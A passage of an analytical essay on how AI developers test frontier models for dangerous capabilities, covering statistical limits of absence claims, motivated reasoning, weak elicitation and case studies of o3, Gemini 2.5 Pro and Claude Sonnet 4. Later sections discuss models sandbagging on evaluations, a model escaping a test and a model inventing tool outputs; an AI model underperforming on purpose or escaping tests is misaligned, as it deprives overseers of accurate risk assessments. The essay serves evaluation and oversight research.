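These numbers assume independent trials, but the trials in a test set are rarely independent because many of the prompts are variations on a few templates. Kaur estimates that a test set with 25 variations per template and a modest correlation between the answers provides about 29 percent of the information that the same number of independent prompts would. A session in which an expert adapts each prompt to the previous answer counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains.

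A more sensitive test can make up for a small number of trials. If a testing campaign detects 90 percent of dangerous models and gives a false alarm for 10 percent of acceptable ones, a single clean result divides the odds that a model is dangerous by nine. Testers can measure the detection rate by running the campaign on a model they know has the capability, called a positive control. Kaur finds that developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. Without that rate, nobody can tell how much a clean result lowers the odds of danger.

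In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi formalize the problem. The tester chooses a success rate that would be worrying, then asks whether the results are strong enough to conclude that the true rate is lower. They applied this to published evaluations and found that several widely cited findings of absence had too few trials to support the policy claims based on them. They also offer a procedure in which the tester checks the evidence after every trial and stops once it passes a limit. When the capability really is absent, this takes up to 40 percent fewer trials on average, so the cost of trials is a weaker excuse for running too few than it may seem.

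*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which tests are least likely to catch an AI system that has only just crossed a threshold. The model places dangers on a single scale of severity and assumes that a system always fails tests above its true level. Only tests between the threshold and that level can then reveal the crossing, and just after the crossing that range is very narrow. If the tests are equally sensitive everywhere, the chance of detection is 1 − e^(−kd), where k is their sensitivity and d is the distance past the threshold. With k set to 1, the chance is 10 percent at a distance of 0.1, 63 percent at a distance of 1, and 95 percent at a distance of 3. Bova and colleagues name competition between developers as one cause of late detection, because it can stop developers from building good tests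 or acting on the results.

More trials don't help if the tasks are the wrong ones. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that a model's failure at a proxy task rules out the real danger only if causing the harm requires the skill that the task measures. They think testers may be able to justify that assumption for human attackers, whose methods can be studied, but see no clear way to justify it for AI systems that act on their own and might find routes no human would take. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that tests in general were "not yet sufficient to rule out" a given harmful capability.

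### How people reach the conclusion they prefer

The decision model describes a developer that calculates its interests. People can also arrive at the conclusion that suits them without making that calculation, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. In a 1990 review, the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people try to build a justification that would convince a neutral observer, and that they reach the conclusion they want only if they can find enough support for it. Their bias affects which evidence they look for and how strictly they judge it. If Kunda is right, motivated reasoning should also be strongest near a threshold, where a reasonable person could defend either answer.

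Peter Ditto and David Lopez showed one way this happens in an experiment published in 1992. Students used a paper strip that never changed colour to test their saliva for an enzyme deficiency the researchers had made up. Some believed an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others believed it meant they had the deficiency. Those who thought the result was bad news took longer to accept it and were more likely to repeat the test.

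Rechecking only the alarming test results can bias an evaluation even if every correction is right. Suppose that, of 100 results, ten wrongly show a dangerous capability and ten wrongly show none. If staff recheck only the alarming results, they may remove all ten false alarms, but they will leave all ten misses in place, so every remaining error will favour the company.

Some unequal treatment of evidence is reasonable, however. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, an essay by a former researcher on cognitive bias, treats motivated reasoning as one of several causes of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Other causes include differences in prior beliefs, and the essay regards several of them as partly rational. Someone with good grounds for thinking a model is weak should be more suspicious of a surprisingly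 high score than of a low one. The essay also notes that the bias compounds because it enters at several stages of thinking. In a company, these might include choosing the test, deciding when it is finished, interpreting the score and writing the system card.

Experiments on individual students can't show how often this happens among teams of specialists who review one another's work. Engineers in older industries have argued about this question for years because they write safety cases for their own systems.

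### Safety cases and confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, the best-known critic of safety cases, examined their role in regulation in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) summarises the objection that people who set out to support a conclusion they have already chosen will look for evidence in its favour and tend to ignore the rest. The problem gets worse when they write the case after finishing the system, because by then the design is hard to change and they are under more pressure to show that the system is safe.

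Critics usually cite the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturers had finished a safety case for the fleet the year before, after nearly four years of work. Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the official inquiry, recalled in a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that the manufacturers had failed to deal properly with 40 percent of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. He found that military safety cases in general tended to give the answer the customer or designer wanted.

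The Nimrod inquiry's report, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That assumption relied on past flights that were no longer representative, because the aircraft were getting old and the air force was flying them harder than before. The report also found incompetence and cynicism, so we can't tell from the accident how much of the failure was due to confirmation bias rather than careless work.

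The engineer Tim Kelly's "Apologetic Safety Case", which Haddon-Cave cites, is closer to the position of an AI developer. Its writers avoid uncomfortable truths about a system already in production because a redesign would be economically or politically unacceptable. In the decision model, this means C has become so large that nobody wants to examine p.

Defenders of safety cases mostly accept that the danger is real. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the criticism credible, but point out that nobody has found out whether most safety activities work. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson, a former regulator of North Sea platforms, disputes Leveson's claim that industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. He found no data to support it. He agrees with Leveson about confirmation bias and says that this is why British and Australian offshore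 regulators challenge each case so rigorously. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable", but proposed renaming them "Risk Cases" so that their writers would stop assuming safety.

Hawkins would have engineers challenge the argument as they write it, stopping after each step to look for reasons it might fail. They would look for evidence that a claim is false and for gaps between the evidence and the claim. If a model fails a capability test with poor elicitation, there is such a gap, because the model may lack the capability, but the test doesn't show this. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, is less hopeful and says researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of confirmation bias.

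Inability arguments are more exposed to this problem than most safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticize the safety cases proposed for advanced AI for concentrating on the decision to deploy, when the developer presents the model as safe because the developer can't find anything wrong with it. Aircraft makers also test their planes, but they justify the planes' safety mainly by the engineering decisions made throughout development. An AI developer that tests a finished model has already paid to train it and probably has a launch date in mind, which is when Hawkins expects the pressure to be worst. Wilkinson's reply is also weaker here because it relies on a regulator who can reject the case, whereas at OpenAI and Anthropic the company's own leaders make the final decision.

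### Telling motivated error from honest error

Motivated error shows up mainly across many decisions, most obviously when most of the mistakes favour the developer. If honest errors were equally likely to go in either direction, ten errors would all favour the developer only about once in a thousand cases.

Errors in capability tests are not evenly split between overestimates and underestimates. In the model of Bova and colleagues, tests can miss a danger but never invent one, so even an honest tester's errors will all be underestimates. Outsiders looking for bias should therefore focus mainly on judgement calls, such as how staff resolved an ambiguous result or which of two reasonable baselines they chose. They can also compare the developer's errors with those of testers who had the same access but no stake in the result.

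A developer may also stop testing when it gets a reassuring result. Suppose a model has the capability, each test detects it 30 percent of the time, and the developer repeats the test after every alarm but accepts the first clean result. The developer will get a clean result within two attempts 91 percent of the time. Stopping early can be legitimate. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi recommend a procedure that does so deliberately, but the tester fixes the stopping rule before seeing any data. Kaur similarly wants developers to register their sampling plans and decision criteria in advance. If a developer has published such a plan, outsiders can check whether it stopped where it said it would.

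The last sign is that only alarming results get extra scrutiny. A developer may explain at length in its system card why a high score exaggerates the danger, for instance because the answers were in the training data, but not discuss why a low score might understate it. While its models are weak, the developer can defend this by saying that a high score is surprising and deserves a second look. That defence fails once earlier models have come close to a threshold, because a low score from a stronger successor is then the surprising result. A developer that is checking honestly will start looking for faults in the tests that produced it.

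## How weak testing makes a model look less capable

A model may fail a test for a dangerous capability because the testers gave it no debugger, allowed it only one attempt or stopped it too early. These choices save money and produce the low scores that developers find reassuring. In a few cases, someone has repeated or rescored a developer's test with more effort, and the score has risen several-fold.

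Weak testing does most damage when people read the result as if the test had been thorough. Suppose a developer starts from even odds that a model has a capability, and the test gives no false alarms. A clean result lowers the probability to 17 percent if the test reveals the capability 80 percent of the time when it is present, but only to 44 percent if the test reveals it 20 percent of the time.

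### Tools, scaffolds and versions

People who look for software flaws use debuggers, and biologists use databases and search engines. A model tested without such tools has a disadvantage that a real user could remove. Anthropic noted in its February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that it had run one set of biology questions without search or bioinformatics tools. There can be good reasons for such limits. Stein-Perlman (2025) points out in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* that Google DeepMind kept Gemini 2.5 Pro off the internet during hacking exercises for security reasons. The attack on Hugging Face later showed what can happen when a model gets out of a test. But the resulting score still describes a model with fewer resources than an attacker could give it.

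The choice of scaffold can matter as much. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) reports tests of an open-weight Chinese model on 83 tasks in areas such as hacking, AI research and general programming. METR's basic scaffold worked well for most leading models, but DeepSeek-V3 tended to repeat the same failing action. METR then switched to a scaffold called Triframe. At each step, the model writes a plan, proposes three commands that follow it and three that ignore it, and rates all six, and the scaffold runs the highest-rated one. DeepSeek-V3 performed significantly better with Triframe, so a tester who used the basic scaffold for every model would have underrated it while appearing to treat all the models alike. Anthropic saw a similar effect in 2026, when an experimental scaffold more than doubled Claude Opus 4.6's result on a task that involved speeding up code.

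METR had no affiliation with DeepSeek and nothing to gain from a low score, yet it described its own elicitation as basic. Weak elicitation on its own is poor evidence of commercial bias, because testers with no stake in the result also run short of time.

A tester may also use a version of the model that refuses dangerous requests. Each refusal counts as a failure, even if the model could give the answer and an attacker could get past the refusal. Developers can avoid this by testing a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet for biology tests when one was available, and ran the hacking tests on both the helpful-only and ordinary versions.

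Developers often keep training a model during testing, so the tested version may differ from the one customers get. When US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the two governments' AI safety institutes, tested OpenAI's o1 before release, they warned that an updated version might give different findings. The post *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking* notes that the company's bioweapons tests also used different versions from the released model. Late training may raise a model's scores by improving its reasoning, or lower them by making it refuse more often. To rely on the earlier results, testers have to repeat a few tasks on the final version.

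Further training is the most expensive kind of elicitation and the easiest to leave out. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) reports that a later DeepSeek model sometimes made up the output of tools it had never run. METR thought that basic training in tool use might greatly improve the model's performance, but did not do that training. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further. If a model stays on the developer's servers, leaving out this training matters if someone steals the weights or the developer lets customers train their own versions.

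An underestimate early in testing can prevent later tests from happening. Anthropic planned to give Claude 3.7 Sonnet the hardest hacking challenges only if the model did well across several kinds of medium challenge, or if experts judged that it greatly helped unskilled attackers. The model solved 4 of 13 medium challenges, so Anthropic didn't run the hardest ones. This is a sensible way to save effort if the testers got the model's best performance on the medium challenges. Otherwise, the hardest tests may be skipped because of poor testing, while it looks as if the model was too weak to need them.

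### One attempt or ten

A model with a 10 percent chance of success on each attempt has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A tester who reports the average success rate will put it at about 10 percent, while one who reports whether the model ever succeeded will usually say yes.

An average success rate over many tasks hides how much extra attempts would help. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 42 programming problems that would each take a person more than an hour, and the model solved 23 percent of them on average. If it had a 23 percent chance on every problem, it would solve about 93 percent of them at least once in ten attempts. If it always solved the same ten problems and only those, ten attempts would not raise its score. The true figure was probably somewhere between, but nobody can work it out from the average. A developer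 could show how much extra attempts would help by publishing the success rate for each problem.

Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because it reasoned that somebody could probably improve a model with a 10 percent success rate easily. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it instead compared the average success rate with a 50 percent threshold. Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that follows developers' safety work, finds the earlier reasoning more convincing but reports that a reasonable person at Anthropic disagrees.

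The better measure depends on the danger. Anthropic's programming threshold was whether a model could reliably do a junior engineer's work, and an engineer who succeeds once in ten tries needs a colleague to find the good attempt. A hacker may need only one success, provided the failures don't alert the defenders. In its hacking tests, Anthropic therefore counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded once in up to 30 attempts.

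The way a test is scored can greatly change how capable a model looks. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated the same model's score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72, according to Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*. Similarly, a hypothetical model that scores 0.75 on one attempt in five and zero on the rest would average 0.15, but its best score in ten attempts would average 0.67.

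The higher figure is more useful if people can easily tell which attempt was best. With research code they often can, because they can run each version and time it. Choosing among ten plans for a biological weapon would be much harder without a laboratory. DeepMind's 0.72 also comes from only one test, so it can't establish that the model could carry out a research project from start to finish. But it does show that the model was much more capable at this task than a score of 0.15 suggests.

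### From 5 to 100 percent on Meta's hacking test

In April 2024 Meta researchers published *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), a set of security tests for language models. For some of the tests, they generated programs of about 100 lines, each with a security flaw, and asked models to exploit the flaws. Most models failed to fully solve these tests. The researchers concluded that such models were unlikely to disrupt hacking or defence in their present state.

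Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security research team, showed that the test was unrealistically hard. Meta had given the model the whole program in a prompt and required a single answer, with no room to write out its reasoning. Glazunov and Brand built a scaffold called Naptime, which let the model browse the code, run Python scripts, watch the program in a debugger and have its solution checked automatically. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps.

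They tested four models, none of them Meta's. One was a retest of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which had scored 0.05 on "buffer overflow" tasks in Meta's paper. In these tasks, the attacker overfills a region of memory to make a program misbehave.

| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
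| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

The design separates the effect of tools from the effect of repeated attempts. Twenty attempts with Meta's prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's score only to 0.20, and every success was a partial solution, worth half marks. Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off at about 0.50 however many attempts they made with this approach. Repeated attempts usually make a full solution more likely, but they helped little here because the model had almost no chance of one on any attempt without tools.

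Tools also did little for the two weaker models, which struggled to use them, partly because the prompt didn't mention that the task was to exploit a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence explaining this, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

Strong elicitation can also produce misleading scores, so a developer that looks for faults in a high score may well find real ones. On a second group of tasks, about more complicated memory errors, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16 in Meta's paper and 0.76 with Naptime and 20 attempts. But some of the generated programs contained an accidental shortcut that made them easy to crash. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, the score fell to 0.55.

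Even the perfect score did not indicate that the model was a dangerous hacker. Every test program contained a flaw that the model could reach by entering text, whereas much of real security research consists of finding the right place to look in a huge system. Glazunov and Brand thought that models still needed substantial progress before they could affect the daily work of security researchers. Meta's conclusion about danger was therefore probably right for the models of 2024, but the low scores on its test were bad evidence for it, because a considerably better hacker would also have scored low.

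The case is also weak evidence of a commercial motive, since Meta's method understated the abilities of its competitors' models too. Meta's next study, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), published that summer, is harder to excuse. According to Stein-Perlman, Meta's researchers listed the lack of tools and written reasoning as a limitation and used the old method anyway. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* found that Llama 3 405B, Meta's own large model, beat the comparison models on a similar exploitation task but lacked "breakthrough exploitation capabilities". Stein-Perlman accepts that Meta's model wasn't in fact dangerous at hacking.

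### Two scores for one Claude model

METR's RE-Bench is a set of research-engineering tasks, such as making machine-learning code run faster. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on modified versions of four of them and reported an average score of 0.24. A score of 0 means the model did no better than the working solution it started with, and 1 means it matched an expert's solution.

Stein-Perlman reports that Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from the previous model, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while METR had earlier got 0.51 from the same model on the same four tasks. That gap of 0.30 is ten times the improvement Anthropic measured from that model to its successor.

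Some of the gap may come from how each tester reported its results. METR divides the time allowed for a task into short runs and keeps the best. For DeepSeek-R1, it used half-hour runs, so a four-hour score was the best of eight, though it chose different run lengths for other models. Anthropic reported an average, which will be lower than a best score even if both testers elicit the model equally well. Stein-Perlman admits to not having worked out how much of the gap this explains. Anthropic also had few results to average, with only four trials on one of the tasks.

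Anthropic wrote that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's because of "internal infrastructural differences", which it hoped to reduce later. This explanation may be true, but the card doesn't give METR's figure or explain which differences mattered. A reader who saw only 0.24 would have placed these models much further from expert performance than one who had also seen 0.51.

Neither figure shows that Claude could automate AI research. Human experts averaged 0.64 on METR's tasks after eight hours, which is still higher than 0.51, although the two averages cover somewhat different tasks. Anthropic also had other evidence, including the programming problems on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell well short of the threshold. The gap between the two figures weakens one part of the argument that the model was safely below the threshold, and it suggests that a developer should allow a wide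 margin for poor elicitation before relying on such a score.

### Scores that rise with the computing budget

Every test of an AI agent has to end at some point, so which model looks stronger, and by how much, depends partly on how much time and computing the tester is willing to pay for. On its general tasks, METR limited DeepSeek-R1 to ten hours and 8 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and noted that the model wasted many of them second-guessing itself. On RE-Bench, DeepSeek-R1's score kept rising as METR allowed more time. With 16 hours per task, it did about as well as OpenAI's o1 did with one hour.

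The UK AI Security Institute measured this more fully in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026). It tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on simulated networks, one of which required a 32-step attack. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, which an attacker could do without special skill, improved performance by up to 59 percent. Each tenfold increase brought a roughly similar gain, and the institute saw no sign of a plateau.

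These results make a single score hard to interpret. If performance is still climbing when the test ends, the score only shows what the model can do for the amount spent on the test. A criminal with a small budget may never get further, but a government could spend a hundred times as much. The developer can test at several budgets and extend the curve to what a plausible attacker could afford. Each larger test costs more, though, and if the model is near a capability threshold, the extra testing will most likely produce a result the developer doesn't want.

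### Less time to test

Commercial pressure is easier to see in testing schedules than in the choice of a scaffold. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had fitted its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet a May launch date. Some safety staff felt pressed to hurry, and the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. A member of the testing team told the newspaper that the schedule was squeezed but the week had been long enough to finish the tests. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

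The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to test new models. Testers of GPT-4 had six months before its release in 2023, and one of them said that they found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that the near-final versions it tested were basically identical to those it released.

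Both reports relied largely on anonymous sources, and neither identified a dangerous capability that OpenAI missed because it hurried. They do show that launch dates limited the time for safety tests, as one would expect at a company with competitors. OpenAI's answer about automation is reasonable but incomplete. Software can run a thousand attempts overnight, but somebody still has to work out why the model failed and decide whether a better prompt or tool would fix it.

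Independent testers have found that improving a model's scaffold takes time. METR needed most of a week to noticeably improve DeepSeek-R1's. When it tested OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024, a small amount of work on the scaffold raised the scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable when METR's access ended. The model did no better than the best public models METR had tested, but METR "could not confidently upper-bound" its capabilities.

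The UK AI Security Institute had even less time with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. It had three working days with a snapshot (a copy of the model saved at one point in its development). That may be enough time to find an obvious danger, but it leaves hardly any to find out why the model failed a task and try again. Unless testers do that, the model's failures are weak evidence that it lacks a capability.

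Several days of tests were enough for OpenAI to announce that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. To rule it out, OpenAI would have had to keep trying to elicit that ability until further effort stopped improving the results.

### Training a model to be as dangerous as possible

In August 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI made an unusually strong effort to test it for dangerous capabilities. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how staff trained the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them by trial and error, giving it a web browser. For hacking, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges with programming tools.

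The resulting model still performed worse than OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had rated below High in both fields. It may have been slightly better at biology than other open-weight models, but it did not advance the state of the art much. OpenAI cited these findings as part of its reason for releasing gpt-oss.

This is much better evidence than a low score from a model with a plain prompt, because the testers did what a determined attacker would do. It still isn't conclusive, because the comparison with o3 is reassuring only if OpenAI had rated o3 correctly, and outsiders may find better training methods after the release. OpenAI also had a special reason to test thoroughly, since it could not add safeguards to gpt-oss after the release. Developers may not make the same effort for the models they sell through their own servers.

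*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, sets out what must be true before a developer can treat a test result as an upper limit on danger. It distinguishes the limits of the people using a model from the possibility that the model itself underperforms.

To find the upper limit of what people could do with a model, the developer needs a team of testers at least as able as the attackers it worries about. Redwood gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably be more numerous and more skilled than the likely lone terrorists. But that comparison holds only while the model and its surroundings stay fixed. If scaffolds and training methods improve, the developer has to test again. It can retest and respond as long as the model stays on secure servers. Once the weights are public, the testers would have to anticipate everything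 the research community might invent.

The other, harder problem is that a model might fail a test it could pass, because it is averse to harmful tasks, imitates the way a person would work, or is sandbagging. Redwood suggests that the developer list such causes and argue that helpful-only training has removed most of them. Aversion to harm probably appears on many tasks, so training on a few dangerous ones should remove it. Sandbagging might survive that training because it might appear only on the most important tests. The developer then has to argue that the model isn't capable of sandbagging, or train it on the specific skill being tested.

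That training helps only if the model would also underperform on the training tasks, the grading penalises underperformance, and the training changes the behaviour. If graders can't recognise the best work a model could do, they can't penalise it for doing less. Human examples may not be good enough either, because models sometimes work best in ways that people don't. On RE-Bench, for instance, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did.

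Developers can test their elicitation by training a model to hide a known ability and then seeing whether their methods recover it. Success is encouraging, but a model that developers taught to underperform may differ from one that learned to do so by itself. Redwood doesn't expect companies to work through all of this now, and would accept simpler approximations if the developer explains them and has good reasons for them.

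When these conditions aren't met, the developer can still assume that the model has the ability. Anthropic judged that it had done too little to draw out Claude Opus 4.6's abilities on a test of whether the model could choose the best moments for rare harmful actions, which made it less confident in the result. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz says he would act as if future models could do this and would be very sceptical of any that failed the test, because failing on purpose would help a model get away with such actions.

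## How strong test results were read as reassuring in 2024 and 2025

Developers have also concluded that a model falls below a capability threshold after it did well on their tests. As models improved, low scores became less common. LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75 percent on the questions about correcting laboratory instructions, close to the roughly 79 percent that human experts scored with internet access, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*.

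When a model scores high on a rule-out test, the developer can no longer cite that test as evidence that the model is safe. The score doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, but the developer needs another reason to conclude that it's safe. In the first half of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each cleared a model but published incomplete reasons for doing so.

### OpenAI's o3 and the biology threshold

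In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) rated o3 below High in every field. For biology, High meant that a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI reported four tests and wrote that several of its tests showed its models "on the cusp" of being able to do this.

| Test | Expert baseline | Result for o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions on the five stages of making a biological weapon | None given | Above 20 percent on every stage, with refusals removed |
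| 350 multiple-choice questions on virology problems | 40 percent (average) | Above the baseline |
| 108 open questions on faulty laboratory protocols | 42 percent (median), 54 percent (consensus) | One version beat the median, none beat the consensus |
| Multiple-choice questions on knowledge that usually comes from experience | 63 percent (80th-percentile PhD), 80 percent (consensus) | Between the two baselines |

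In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman reads the last three results as matching or substantially beating the experts. That is too strong for the protocol questions, where most versions of o3 did worse than the median scientist. But the version that beat the median was helpful-only and could browse the web, so it is the most relevant to a determined attacker. At its best, o3 did better than a typical expert on all three tests that had a baseline, but worse than the expert consensus on two of them.

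OpenAI didn't explain which of these results led it to rate o3 below High. It wrote in its summary that o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, and that this risk is limited because experts already know a great deal. But the High threshold concerns novices, and the summary gives no reason to think o3 wouldn't help them.

Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) had offered some evidence about novices. Deep Research is a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes reports, and it ran on an early version of o3. Outside experts who had made limited use of the model thought it would not "fully" enable the average novice to create a biological threat. This finding was weaker than OpenAI needed, because a model can meaningfully help a novice without fully enabling them.

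### Deep Research and professional hacking challenges

Deep Research was the first model OpenAI rated Medium for cybersecurity. Under its framework at the time, OpenAI could not release a model that still rated High after safeguards, so a higher rating could have blocked the launch.

The main evidence came from more than 100 public capture-the-flag challenges, each of which OpenAI counted as solved if the model succeeded within 12 attempts. The released version solved 70 percent of the professional-level challenges with web access and 47 percent without it. OpenAI wrote that even 70 percent was below its cut-off for High, but it didn't publish the cut-off.

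Stein-Perlman gives the score without internet access as 70 percent, which doesn't match these figures for the released version. The criticism may refer to a research version that OpenAI also tested, after adjusting its settings and tools to improve performance without browsing.

The 70 percent figure overstates the released model's skill because the model sometimes found published solutions online. When OpenAI removed those attempts, the success rate per attempt on professional challenges fell from 29.6 to 17.7 percent, and web access no longer made a significant difference. OpenAI checked a high score more closely than a low one, but it published the analysis, and the flaw it found in the test was real.

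OpenAI also argued that these challenges differ from real attacks. The player gets one well-defined task and a hint, and knows that a flaw exists. A real attacker has to chain several flaws together, avoid detection and work out which weaknesses matter. This is a good argument, but it would apply equally to a score of 100 percent, so once a model does well on such challenges, only a harder test can support the claim that it can't carry out real attacks.

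OpenAI had promised to build a test using simulated networks, and it had results by the time it released o3. One network was modelled on a small online retailer, and the other was a simpler pair of machines. o3 couldn't complete either attack alone or with a rough plan, but it succeeded when OpenAI gave it part of the solution code. Pattern Labs, an outside security firm, found that o3 solved none of the firm's four hard challenges and would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. The case for rating o3 below High was therefore much stronger in cybersecurity than in biology, even though o3 had solved 59 percent of the professional capture-the-flag challenges without browsing.

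### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind's biology threshold describes a model that could help a poorly resourced attacker enough to substantially increase their ability to cause mass casualties. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report, as Fortune (2025) pointed out at the time. It later published the model's scores on six multiple-choice tests, five in biology and one in chemistry. The model beat the best earlier Gemini on all six. Google DeepMind published no human scores for comparison and didn't say what score would have raised concern.

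Google DeepMind's experts asked the model open-ended questions and judged some of the answers technically precise and potentially actionable. The company acknowledged that the model might lower barriers at several stages of an attack, but concluded that it was below the threshold because the model did not "consistently or completely" get a user through the key bottleneck stages.

This reasoning is plausible if an attacker who gets stuck at one stage ends up with no weapon. But a model meets the threshold if it gives significant assistance, and it could do that while failing at some stages, particularly if the attacker already knows how to complete them. Google DeepMind would have had to show that its imagined attacker couldn't complete the stages where the model failed.

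The company defends the multiple-choice tests by saying they measure knowledge that an attacker needs but that isn't enough to cause harm. By that reasoning, a low score is reassuring, but a high score doesn't show whether the model is dangerous. The company also sets internal alert levels well below its thresholds so that it gets a warning before a model crosses one.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did set off such an alert in cybersecurity, where it solved 6 of the 12 hardest challenges in a new test of attack skills. Google DeepMind disclosed the alert, planned more frequent testing and sped up its work on safeguards. Stein-Perlman accepts that the model's cybersecurity scores were low enough to suggest it was safe. The company reported no alert in biology, but it hasn't published the alert level, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came.

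### Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. It gave Opus 4 the ASL-3 protections because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed its biology threshold, but it judged that Sonnet 4 had not. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Unlike OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic published cut-offs for most of its biology tests.

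| Test | Anthropic's cut-off | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial, planning a biological weapon | Acceptable up to 2.8×, significant added risk from 5× | 1.70× | 2.53× |
| Long virology task 1 | Ruled out below 0.50, ruled in above 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Long virology task 2 | Ruled out below 0.50, ruled in above 0.80 | 0.635 | 0.72 |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | As good as experts on more than 80 percent | Better on 17 of 33 | Better on 17 of 33 |
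| Virology troubleshooting | Expert average of 22.1 percent | Above | Above |
| LAB-Bench, four parts | Human level on all four | Approaching human level | At or above human level on three |

On the long virology tasks, Sonnet 4 scored between Anthropic's two thresholds, too high to rule out the capability but not high enough to establish it. Anthropic's own rule called for more evaluation when a score fell in this range. In discussing the results, however, the company wrote only that Sonnet 4 "remains below our rule-in threshold", though the question was whether the capability could be ruled out.

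The LAB-Bench result has a similar problem. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, it said LAB-Bench was saturated and that it would "no longer consider it a valid rule-out evaluation", as quoted by Stein-Perlman. Three months later, it reported LAB-Bench scores for the stronger Claude 4 models without repeating this caveat. The scores fell below the cut-off, which a reader would naturally have taken as evidence that the models were safe. In the same document, Anthropic did call the virology troubleshooting test saturated, because even Claude 3.7 Sonnet had beaten the experts, so it wasn't hiding the problem of saturation in general.

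Stein-Perlman calls the cut-offs for the uplift trial and the knowledge questions "absurd", and the arithmetic supports much of this criticism. In the trial, people with only basic internet resources scored 25 percent on average. The upper cut-off was five times their score, or 125 percent, which no model could have reached. On the knowledge questions, both Claude models beat the experts about half the time, as a model exactly as good as the experts would. Anthropic used these questions to represent a novice with a model's help, so a novice whom the model had raised to expert level would have fallen far short of the cut-off. Anthropic warned that human grading made this test unreliable.

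The lower cut-off in the uplift trial, 2.8 times, did matter. Opus 4 came in below it, at 2.53 times, and Anthropic still decided that this was too close to rule out the danger. Sonnet 4 was further below, but the trial had only 8 to 10 people in each group, and Anthropic gave the control group's score as 25 percent plus or minus 13 points. If that is a margin of error on the average, the control group's true average could have been 15 percent, and Sonnet 4's 42 percent would then have been an uplift of 2.8 times, which is the cut-off. The Sonnet 4 group also used an early version of the model that was probably less capable than the one Anthropic released.

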